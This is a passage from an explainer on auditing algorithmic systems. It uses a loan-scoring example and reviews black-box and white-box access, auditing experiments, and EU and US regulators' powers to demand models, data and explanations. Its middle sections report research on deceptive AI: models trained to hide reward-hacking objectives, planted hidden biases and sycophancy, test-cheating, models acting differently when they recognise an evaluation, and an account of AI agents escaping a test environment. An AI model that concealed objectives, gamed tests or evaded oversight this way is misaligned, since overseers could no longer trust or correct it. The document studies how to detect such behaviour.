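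For the strict lender with 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 200 applicants of unknown sex would make the audit almost useless, because the approval rate for women could be anywhere from 17.5% to 34.2%, and its ratio to the men's 30% anywhere from 0.58 to 1.14. Across the New York audits, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this worst-case assumption. If the missing candidates were distributed among the groups like the others, 28% of the ratios were below 0.8.

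An auditor can narrow the range by estimating people's traits from their names and addresses, as Blattner and colleagues did with credit files. New York forbids this in its bias audits. American lenders may need it more, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans. But errors in the estimates tend to make a gap between groups look smaller. If the estimates put one person in five in the wrong group at random, the strict lender's true ratio of 0.70 would appear to be 0.81, and the lender would pass. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for this but needs a larger sample.

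A firm can determine an audit's result by choosing which records to supply. New York's law doesn't fix the period that the data must cover, and some of the 2024 audits appear to have reused data from the previous year. Reversing the burden of proof is only a partial answer, because the lender would have a reason to supply more records but could still choose flattering ones. The regulator has to set the period and select the cases itself, then check the total against another source, such as the lender's accounts.

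### Rare failures and unknown causes

Testing finds common problems much more easily than rare ones. If a fault affects one applicant in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 will miss it about 90% of the time, and an auditor would need about 30,000 applications for a 95% chance of including at least one case. Cen and Alur suggest choosing each query based on the previous answers. A regulator that saw the score jump between incomes of €30,000 and €35,000 could find Anna's cut-off at €32,000 in about a dozen more queries. This method works when earlier answers indicate where to look next, but they would give no hint of a wrong entry in Anna's payment record.

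A gap between groups also doesn't reveal what caused it. Critics sometimes underestimate how much queries can help the regulator find the cause. The regulator could resubmit every application to Anna's lender, raising any income below €32,000 to that amount and changing nothing else. If the model then approved 73% of men and 71% of women, the income rule would account for seven points of the nine-point gap. The regulator still wouldn't know who chose the rule, whether they foresaw its effect, or whether another rule would have predicted repayment as well. Cen and Alur concede that black-box tests can't answer questions about intentions, and people who want deeper access begin their argument with that limit.

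### When an unequal outcome is unlawful

Even a large, well-measured gap may be lawful. In US employment law, it is usually only the start of a case. The employer can defend a test that disadvantages one group by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business, and the other side can answer that the employer refused a less harmful alternative. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, says in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the central issue is whether a screening device measures what the job requires, which an auditor can't determine from approval rates. European law on sex discrimination in services such as loans similarly lets a lender justify a neutral rule that puts women at a particular disadvantage.

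Lawyers call this kind of liability "disparate impact". A US executive order of April 2025 made such cases a low priority for federal agencies. The order can't repeal the provisions Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act, so rejected job applicants can still sue over a gap, but they can expect less help from the government.

The rule for credit was always less secure, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't mention effects. The rule came from the official commentary on Regulation B, which for decades said that the Act might forbid a neutral practice with unequal results unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing this language and stating that the Act doesn't support disparate impact claims. Given that proposal and the executive order, an approval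 gap alone is a weak basis for a federal case against a lender in 2026. The Fair Housing Act also covers home loans, and the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under it in 2015. States also have their own fair-lending laws.

Under the bureau's proposed wording, a regulator would have to show that a lender intentionally treated people differently, for instance by using a neutral factor as a stand-in for sex. Changing "woman" to "man" on an application won't reveal such intent if the model never receives the applicant's sex, as with Anna's lender, because both versions get the same score. To prove that the lender chose its income cut-off in order to exclude women, the regulator would need the emails and design records of the people who chose it.

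## The view that auditors need access to the model, its data and its records

Test applications can't show why Anna's lender uses an income cut-off of €32,000. The software firm's training program may have found that figure in past repayment records, or somebody may have typed it in. Anna scores 590 in both cases, so the regulator would have to look at the firm's records to find out.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need such records and also need to see inside the model. They surveyed the available testing methods and concluded that these two kinds of access, called outside-the-box and white-box, allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone, which only lets auditors query the model and see its outputs. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a clean result means little if the auditor could only send the model a few hundred queries. When they wrote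 in early 2024, the publicly known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied almost entirely on black-box access.

### What each kind of access adds

For the loan model, each kind of access answers some questions and leaves others open:

| Access | A question it answers | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: the regulator submits applications and sees "yes" or "no" | Would €2,000 more income have got Anna the loan? | How many points short was she? |
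| Grey-box: the regulator also sees the score | How many points short was she? | Does the model contain a rule that none of the test applications set off? |
| White-box: the regulator can open the model | Does the model contain such a rule? | Did anyone at the lender know how the rules would affect women? |
| Outside-the-box: the regulator can read data, documents and logs | Did anyone at the lender know? | Does the model in use still match the documents? |

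The question in the last row sends the regulator back to running the model, since accurate documents may describe last year's version.

Inspecting the model can also reveal things nobody thought to test. The lender's three trees have two possible results each, so they can produce only eight scores: 540, 560, 570, 590, 600, 620, 630 and 650. Applicants with the 45-point penalty for low income and a missed payment get 590 at most, and everyone else gets at least 600. The threshold is 600, so debts and time in the job never change a decision. The regulator could ask why the lender collects those details.

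A regulator might notice the same pattern after many test applications, but it couldn't rule out exceptions. Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries can prove that a model has a fault but can't prove that it has none without further assumptions. Suppose the model had a fourth tree that took 80 points from people over 70 who had moved house in the past month. Random test applications would probably miss such a rare case, but anyone with access to the model's trees could read the rule. Even with hundreds of trees, a short program could list every condition.

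A neural network has no such list of rules. But an auditor with white-box access can calculate how its output responds to small changes in each input, and use that to search for failures. According to Casper and colleagues, many black-box search methods estimate the same responses more slowly.

Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If the lender ran a fraud filter before the scoring model, the regulator would see only a refusal and might blame the wrong component. Queries alone also don't reveal whether the firm has adjusted the model to pass the audit. A firm that knows the test cases can change the model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

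Outside-the-box access helps the auditor decide where to look. If the software firm's own tests covered men and women but not part-time workers, the regulator can start with part-time workers. The training data might show that the firm had few repayment records for them. If a report from before the launch mentions the nine-point gap in approval rates, the lender can't say that it came as a surprise. Casper and colleagues also expect developers to take fewer risks if they must show their records to an auditor.

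### The industry's case for testing outputs

In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on a draft of the AI Act, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

Google's claim has some merit, though. The source code of a machine learning system is largely the program that trained the model, and the software firm could use the same program to train a thousand different loan models. Reading every line of it wouldn't reveal Anna's score. Cen and Alur similarly say that only the finished model can establish how a system behaves. But Google's claim is about performance, and a regulator has other questions too. Code can contain a threshold or filter added by hand, and the record of changes may show who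 added it and when.

A recent set of simulations suggests that the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large its own network was. Cen is one of the two scholars who had called black-box access the minimum for any audit.

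In the first task, the auditor had to estimate the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with five inputs each, closer in size to a loan model than to a chatbot. Seeing inside the model reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points. Going from 4 queries to 100 reduced it by 4 to 10 points, provided that the auditor's network was reasonably large. For approval gaps, this supports Google's argument, because a gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs and the auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone.

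The second task was to detect cheating. When the auditor submitted an application, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a similar application that had received the opposite result. The researchers measured how often the auditor would rate a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.50 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only "yes" or "no" stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it made. Seeing the model's raw score raised this by 0.08 on average, and seeing all its internal layers raised it by about another 0.11, to roughly 0.69.

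Output tests are a good way to measure a gap if the outputs are real, but a poor way to check whether they are. However, an auditor that ranks the two answers wrongly three times in ten has grounds only for a closer look. The simulated developer also did not try to fake the internal layers. Goyal and colleagues think that faking them convincingly would be harder than changing one answer, though an auditor would need more sophisticated methods to detect this.

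Anna's lender uses a model with no internal layers to show, but it could report the points from each of the model's three trees. The regulator might accept a total score of 620 for Anna's application on its own. If the lender had to report each tree's points, the regulator could see that her low income and missed payment should have lowered her score by 45 points.

### The hidden-objective experiment

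A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, can have tens of billions of weights, which makes reading it directly impractical. A lender might use one to summarise applicants' letters or answer their questions. Researchers run "auditing games" to test whether auditors can discover something hidden in such a model. The researchers plant a behaviour in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

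The best-known auditing game is from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the model in it as a reward hacker, meaning it pursued a high score in training instead of doing what its developers wanted. Marks and colleagues then used attempts to extract a confession to train the model to conceal this objective. Without this step, an auditor might have found the objective just by asking the model.

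Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. Goyal and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send inputs and receive outputs through an API, did not.

People who favour deeper access would predict this result, but four teams are too few to establish much. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with only the API. That team may also have been less experienced or unlucky. Because the other teams had both the weights and the training data, the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered. If the useful clues were in the training data, the experiment is better evidence for outside-the-box access than for white-box access. This distinction matters to a regulator because a firm might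 offer one and withhold the other.

Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same people, because they now know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues do cite another game, in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. They respond to the small numbers by replacing the human teams with a program that can play as often as necessary.

### Whether looking inside a language model produces evidence

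Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal activity relates to its behaviour. Casper and colleagues give an example of how it could help an auditor who worries that a chatbot will flatter its users' political views. Finding no flattery in many test conversations would prove little. The auditor would have much stronger evidence that the chatbot won't treat conservatives and liberals differently if no classifier could tell from its internal activity which of the two a user was.

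An auditor could apply the same idea to a lender's language model by testing whether a classifier can predict an applicant's sex from the model's internal activity after it has read her letter. Success would give the auditor a reason to investigate further, but it wouldn't prove that the model uses her sex, because the model may encode that Anna is a woman without this affecting the summary. If the classifier fails, the model is unlikely to be using her sex, though a better classifier might still detect it.

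*AuditBench* is a broader test of such methods. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in 56 versions of an open language model, including a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of flattering the user. They varied how they planted each behaviour and how thoroughly they trained the model to hide it. An automated investigator, running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any was right.

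The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The best black-box tool, in which a second model wrote many varied prompts, raised the success rate to 58.0%. The white-box tools did worse than the best black-box tool, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the model. On one of the easier types of model, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On the models with the most thorough training in concealment, the investigator did slightly worse with them than without.

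Looking inside did help with one model, which had a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation. The investigator identified it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks the model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts. The tool showed concepts related to regulation and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy until the bias became apparent. But with two of the black-box tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

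In other cases the investigator had the internal evidence but failed to use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The same tool found concepts related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have made the connection, and Sheshadri and colleagues think stronger investigators may make better use of what a tool finds. Another tool, meant to push models towards honesty, often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and it reduced the investigator's success rate to 22.3%.

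The test is also generous to every tool because it allows ten guesses. A regulator that made ten accusations against a lender, only one of them correct, would have a weak case in court. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results from these games can vary considerably with how researchers trained the model, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to natural behaviour.

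Lie detectors have a related problem. In the third task set by Goyal and colleagues, the auditor had to tell whether four open language models were lying. For these models, 0.50 again means guessing:

| What the auditor had | Average result |
|---|---|
| 3,000 labelled replies, without internal layers | 0.90 |
| 100 labelled replies, with one internal layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 labelled replies, with one internal layer | 0.98 |

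Access to one layer therefore helped more than thousands of extra examples, and further layers added almost nothing. This would suit both the auditor and the firm, because the firm could keep most of the model private. But the detectors had been trained on models instructed to lie. When the researchers tested them on other kinds of lie, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access. Two of the detectors did no better than guessing on one kind, in which a model changed its usual answer after a user stated a harmful purpose. An auditor seldom knows in advance how a model might lie, so a detector's results on familiar lies are weak evidence of its reliability in a real audit.

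An auditor who is also allowed to fine-tune the model, which means training a copy a little further on new examples, can check whether unwanted abilities or behaviours resurface. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning detected hidden behaviours in controlled settings even when the researchers didn't know what triggered them. Nobody has yet compared the method with other kinds of audit.

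Developers already use evidence from inside their own models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during behavioural audits and found that in 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. Someone reading only the conversations would miss any awareness the model didn't express, so the internal evidence changed how far anyone should trust the behavioural results. But cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an outsider can learn that a test may be unreliable but can't correct the result.

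*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) likewise reports that a model often considered that it might be under evaluation, so its good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. This problem is limited to systems that can recognise a test. The lender's three trees can't, so they give the same score to Anna and to a test application with her figures.

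For now, interpretability gives auditors of language models useful leads that they must confirm by other means. The institute's earlier report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), came to a similar view after interviews with 25 experts. It calls white-box methods a promising backstop. Simple methods are starting to appear in commercial systems, but more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for most safety-critical uses. These findings come mainly from developers, government testers and researchers working with open models. An outside auditor of a commercial language model often has only API access, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), even that is at the developer's discretion.

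### Leaks, remote access and secure rooms

Firms' main objection to deeper access is that their models and trade secrets could leak. This risk is real even before an auditor sees any weights. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that someone who sees the probabilities a language model assigns to words may be able to work out its size and parts of its design. An evaluator who works for several companies could also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

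A firm can give an auditor supervised remote access, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The model stays on the firm's servers, and the auditor sends in analyses to run on it and gets the results back, but cannot copy the weights. In one version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them for the firm to run on the real system. The firm can log everything the auditor does and give the auditor a temporary account that covers only the necessary files.

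It is hard to decide which results are safe to return. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of a network's weights probably reveals little of value, while certain combinations of weights and internal activity could allow someone to reconstruct the model. They therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. Without an outside adjudicator, a firm could call every awkward request a security risk.

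Hiding the weights of a small model offers little protection. A regulator that could see the scores Anna's lender produces could probably reconstruct all three trees from a few dozen well-chosen applications. The lender would have to rely on the regulator's duty of confidentiality. If Anna asked for the same details, an authority or a court would weigh her interest against the lender's, as the CJEU has required.

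An auditor who needs more freedom than remote access allows can work in a secure room on the firm's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Financial auditing offers a legal precedent. Financial auditors see sensitive information under confidentiality clauses and written terms of engagement, and US law adds rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also note that a developer's staff may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors do, because AI firms regularly recruit from one another.

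A secure room does not guarantee a thorough audit. In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were physically closer to the system than almost any outside auditor, but they had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

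### Time, expertise and who chooses the auditor

Deeper audits also take more time and effort from both sides. The developer's staff have to set up the safeguards, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a long audit may delay a product. Charnock and colleagues suggest that firms appoint one person to deal with auditors and follow common standards, so they don't have to negotiate the terms from scratch for each audit. They also treat time as part of access, alongside the model and the information about it. Two outside evaluators had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, which leaves little time to repeat a test or follow up a strange result.

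The investigation at OpenAI's offices took 18 working days. A supervisor that spent as long on each of 50 lenders every year would need about four full-time examiners. This would be expensive if they had to examine large language models, because people who can do so command high salaries. For models made of decision trees, the supervisor could employ ordinary statisticians.

Not every audit needs the deepest access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, calls for developers who sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a small update, while grey-box access with substantial information would suit a large jump in ability. They would reserve white-box access with comprehensive information for cases such as a release decision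 that depends on the results. A financial supervisor could use a similar scale, checking outcomes first and asking for the model and its records if something looks wrong. The drawback is that a cheating lender would try to make its outcomes look normal.

Greater access can make an auditor more dependent on the firm. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed in similar terms. A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators published. The companies worried about leaks, and the measures under discussion included having their employees watch the evaluators at work. Readers can't tell why a firm redacted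 a passage, and someone with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information a firm wants to protect can be the same information readers need to judge a model's risks.

More than 100 researchers and others signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. They want evaluators to keep full editorial control and to disclose what kind of access they have. They also say the evaluating organisation should not belong to an AI company, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on its findings.

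Those conditions would exclude the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not an evaluator's hope of being invited back. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the rules in the forum's more detailed standard overlook pending job offers and can't stop a firm from using future access to influence present findings. An evaluator who expects to need the firm's permission next year has a reason to soften this year's report, even if nobody at the firm asks them to.

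The problem will remain as long as the firm decides which auditors get access. A financial supervisor with a legal right to a lender's files can return the next year even if the lender disliked the last report.

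## What regulators can legally demand to see

A regulator with statutory powers doesn't need the lender's consent, but it can demand only what the statute allows. In Europe, several authorities could investigate the lender's decision to refuse Anna, or a similar decision by an employer or online platform.

| Authority | Documents | Data | Ability to query | Source code | Explanations from staff |
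|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority (GDPR, Article 58) | Any information it needs | All personal data it needs | No specific right, but access to equipment | No specific rule | The firm must answer; questioning individuals depends on national law |
| Market surveillance authority (AI Act, Article 74) | The developer's full documentation | Training, validation and testing data | Through general powers to test products | As a last resort | No specific right, but it can request information |
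| Fundamental-rights authority (AI Act, Article 77) | Through the market surveillance authority | Through the market surveillance authority | Can ask for a test | No specific right | No specific right |
| AI Office, for general-purpose models (AI Act, Articles 91 and 92) | On request | Information about the data, on request | Yes, in an evaluation | Yes, in an evaluation | Information from the firm |
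| AI Office, for some AI systems (AI Act, Article 75a) | Full documentation | Training, validation and testing data | Can order access to the system | As a last resort | Yes, including oral answers |
| European Commission (Digital Services Act, Articles 40, 69 and 72) | On request and in inspections | Whatever it needs to check compliance | Can order access to algorithms | No separate rule | Yes, including from key staff |
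| Auditor hired by a platform (Digital Services Act, Article 37) | All that are relevant | All that are relevant | No specific right | No specific rule | Answers to oral or written questions |

Where the table shows no specific right, a more general power may still be enough.

### Data protection authorities

The GDPR has the broadest wording. Under Article 58, an authority can order a firm to hand over any information the authority needs for its work. It can also audit the firm and enter its premises to access the equipment that processes the data. The authority could therefore ask Anna's lender for her application, the March model and the threshold, and compare them with the explanation she received.

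The power covers controllers and processors (organisations that handle personal data on a controller's behalf). If the software firm runs the model on its own servers and scores applicants for the lender, it is a processor, and the authority can order it to answer. If it only sold the lender a copy and never handles applicants' data, it is neither, and the authority has to rely on whatever information the lender has.

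### Documents and data under the AI Act

The AI Act is enforced on the model of product safety law, under which national market surveillance authorities check goods on sale. For AI systems that regulated lenders use in their financial services, the market surveillance authority is normally the financial supervisor, although a member state can choose another.

*Article 74*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems to give the authority full access to their documentation and to the training, validation and testing data they used in development, as far as the authority needs them. Developers use validation data to tune the model or choose between versions, and testing data to measure how well the finished model performs. Because this duty falls on the developer, the authority can request records directly from the software firm that the lender never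 had.

The supervisor can access the documents and data sets remotely through an application programming interface (API). But the provision does not expressly entitle the supervisor to send a made-up application through the model.

Regulators may also be able to examine an AI system under the EU's general regulation on market surveillance, which covers AI systems as well as other products. It lets authorities acquire samples of a product, under a false identity if necessary, and reverse-engineer them. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, they can do this remotely. These powers are easy to apply to a toy or a copy of a program, but harder to apply to a model that exists only on the firm's servers.

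Most of the duties a supervisor would check with these powers start only in December 2027, and many older models will be exempt. Until then, Article 74 is of limited use against Anna's lender.

### When an authority can get the source code

Article 74(13) sets stricter conditions for source code. An authority has to get through four steps:

1. The system must be high-risk. Credit scoring is on the list.
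2. The authority must make a reasoned request, so it can't simply ask for everything.
3. It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. These cover risk management, data quality, documentation, logging, transparency towards deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
4. It must have exhausted the tests, audits and checks it can base on the developer's data and documents, or these must have proved insufficient.

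A supervisor that wants to know who chose the €32,000 income cut-off could connect the question to data quality, because developers must examine their data for possible bias. It would then read the documentation, where the developer might have written that the training program found the figure in past repayments. To check this, the supervisor's statisticians could fit similar trees to the same data. If their cut-off kept coming out near €27,000, the documentation would have failed to explain the model, and the supervisor would have a good argument for seeing the code.

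If their cut-off came out near €32,000, the request would probably fail, even if somebody had typed the number in. The conditions therefore work better against a developer whose records are incomplete or contradictory than against one that has falsified them competently. The supervisor also couldn't use this route just to check whether the lender's letter to Anna was truthful, because Article 86's right to an explanation is not among the requirements in Section 2.

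It is also unclear whether "source code" includes the trained model or only the program that trained it. A draft of the Commission's rules for evaluating general-purpose models lists source code and model weights separately, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. A developer could cite that draft to argue that a right to see source code does not include a right to see the weights. The supervisor could answer that it needs the trees as part of the technical documentation, which seems reasonable for a model of three rules.

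### Authorities that protect fundamental rights

An equality body that suspects a lender of discriminating against women sends its request for documentation about the high-risk uses in Annex III to the market surveillance authority. The authority must provide the material and, where necessary, obtain it from the developer or deployer. Before the amendments of July 2026, the equality body could request the documentation itself and only had to inform the authority. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* prints the old and new versions of the provision side by side.

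The new version covers "information" as well as documentation, but it makes the equality body depend on a financial supervisor that may have other priorities. The supervisor must still act without undue delay, and the equality body keeps any power it has under other laws to question the lender directly.

If the documents aren't enough to establish whether the lender has broken the law, the equality body can ask the supervisor to organise a test of the system. The supervisor must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the equality body. This is the AI Act's clearest provision for testing a high-risk system on behalf of people who may have suffered discrimination. The equality body could use the test to find out how much of the gap in approvals comes from the income cut-off.

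### The AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, such as large language models. It starts by requesting information from the developer. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can evaluate a model itself if that information is insufficient or if the AI Act's scientific panel formally warns of a systemic risk. It can then demand access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses faces a fine.

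For source code, this is less restrictive than Article 74(13), because the AI Office doesn't have to exhaust every other check first. The Commission's draft rules were more specific about access, mentioning weights, internal access and access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. This is close to what supporters of white-box audits want.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also made the AI Office responsible for many AI systems built by the same developer as their underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, Article 75a lets the AI Office order firms to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for oral explanations. They can order a firm to keep relevant data, which could stop it from deleting an old model during an investigation.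 A firm that withholds information after a formal decision risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

These powers have gaps. If a company such as OpenAI sold its own recruitment tool, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI, while national authorities would supervise the employers using the tool. The financial supervisor still oversees credit systems that banks themselves provide, but it has no equally explicit right to an explanation.

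### The regulator's own right to an explanation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, has the most detailed right of this kind. This right applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40(3), as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires them to "explain the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of their algorithmic systems on request, expressly including recommender systems, which choose what people see. Either the Commission or the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established, can make the request.

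If the same rule applied to Anna's lender, its four terms would produce quite different answers:

- **Design:** the lender wants to predict defaults and approves applicants who score at least 600.
- **Logic:** low income combined with a missed payment costs 45 points.
- **Functioning:** last year the system approved 70% of men and 61% of women.
- **Testing:** the software firm compared results for men and women before launch but didn't look at part-time workers.

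Anna's own right under the GDPR covers the logic and how it produced her result, but not the test results or other people's approval rates. A regulator using Article 40(3) also doesn't need a complaint or an individual decision, and can act whether or not a human took part.

The right is limited to checking compliance with the Digital Services Act, so the Commission could use it to ask how a platform assesses the risks of its recommender system, but not to settle an ordinary contract dispute. The right also doesn't specify a method or level of detail for the explanation, so a platform could send SHAP values, a diagram or twenty pages of prose, and will prefer whichever makes it look best.

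The explanation is more useful to the Commission than Anna's letter is to her because the Commission can check it. *DSA Recital 96* lists data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of algorithms as examples of what authorities may require. According to Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, the Commission can order access to a platform's databases and algorithms under Article 72. Its officials can also question key personnel during an inspection under Article 69. So if a platform said that its recommender ignored users' political views, the Commission could ask the engineers which signals it uses, request the test results, and look for those signals in the system.

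Investigators can also learn from an explanation the names of records to request. It is hard to request a report on part-time workers if nobody outside the firm knows it exists. A platform that refuses to explain can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, as for other breaches of the Act.

Article 37 adds a yearly independent audit. According to Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, the auditor judges how transparent the platform's algorithms are and whether its measures against the risks it has identified are adequate and effective. The platform must provide relevant data, open its premises and answer questions. It chooses and pays the auditor, although the Act restricts other business between them and bans fees that depend on the result.

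### Bank supervision

Bank supervisors were examining models long before the AI Act. In the US, federal law lets examiners go through a bank's books and question its officers. SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance, described what examiners would expect to find when they used these existing powers.

Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning that people who understood a model but had no stake in it should criticise it and be able to get it changed. Banks were to keep an inventory of their models and document each one well enough for somebody unfamiliar with it, such as an examiner, to understand its workings, limits and main assumptions. Meeting this standard takes more than a list of feature attributions, because the documentation also has to cover why the bank chose the model and when not to trust it.

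The guidance also said that a bank buying a model should get evidence of how the vendor designed and tested it. If the vendor wouldn't disclose the code, the bank should rely more on testing how changes to the inputs affect the outputs and on comparisons with other models. For some services that banks buy, US regulators can also examine the supplier as if the bank were doing the work itself.

Canada is extending this tradition to AI through Guideline E-23, issued by its federal supervisor of banks and insurers. The guideline takes effect in May 2027 and explicitly covers machine learning. The supervisor expects institutions to list their models, including those they buy, rate them by risk and manage them from design to retirement. In July, Friesen (2026) reported in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators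 how their AI reaches decisions.

A supervisor in this system usually reads the bank's own criticism of a model before doing any tests. This saves a lot of work, but a weakness that the bank's reviewers and developers have in common could go unnoticed for years.

### Audits of large AI developers

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). The law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

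California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require less. Both make large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law applies from January 2027. The state learns what a developer plans to do and what has gone badly wrong. An auditor with access to internal records could also find out whether the developer followed its plan in an ordinary month.

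All three laws are about severe harm from very capable models, so they wouldn't help anyone investigating Anna's loan.

### When the firm that must answer lacks the evidence

Even a regulator with broad powers can't obtain records that the firm doesn't have. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026), points out that the organisation that must explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. Companies that connect their software to an outside AI service often log the inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the instructions the model received, the documents it retrieved or the decision threshold. In Anna's case, such a log would show her income and her score of 590, but not that the lender required 600 in March.

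Companies may also delete logs before a regulator asks to see them. When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start to apply, developers and deployers will have to keep automatic logs for at least six months. If an employer's software rejected an applicant in March and she complained in November, the employer could lawfully have deleted the log in September. Banks keep these logs with the other records that financial law requires, often for longer.

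Supply chains cause another delay. If a lender used a language model to summarise applicants' letters, the national supervisor might need facts that only the model's developer has. According to a copy of Article 75 published by Mishcon de Reya, a supervisor that has tried everything else can turn to the AI Office, which then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. The AI Office may leave out something whose importance only the supervisor would recognise.

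One of the new amendments could make discrimination easier for firms to find but harder for a hired auditor to verify. Since July 2026, deployers as well as developers may use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, if nothing else would work. But they must not let other parties access this data, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias. A lender could therefore report that it had found and closed a gap between ethnic groups, but no longer have the data an auditor would need to recalculate that gap.

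According to a recital in the same regulation, authorities can use evidence gathered under the AI Act in a Digital Services Act investigation, or the reverse, only if the company agrees.

### Explanations from past outputs alone

Regulators that can see a system's decisions but can't query it have trouble using LIME and SHAP, which typically need the system's answers to hundreds or thousands of altered inputs for each explanation. *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs only decisions the system has already made.

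Imagine a clerk who has to guess whether the lender refused an applicant, from a file in which somebody has blacked out entries at random. The method looks for the numbers that would help the clerk most, whichever entries remain visible:

C(x) ≈ F(Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + G), summed over the visible entries j

C(x) is the system's output for applicant x, and G is the starting guess before the clerk has seen anything. Each fⱼ(xⱼ) is the amount by which one entry should change the guess, and serves as that entry's importance. F turns the sum into a probability for yes-or-no decisions and leaves it unchanged for numerical ones. The method fits the numbers once for the whole data set, so further explanations take almost no computation.

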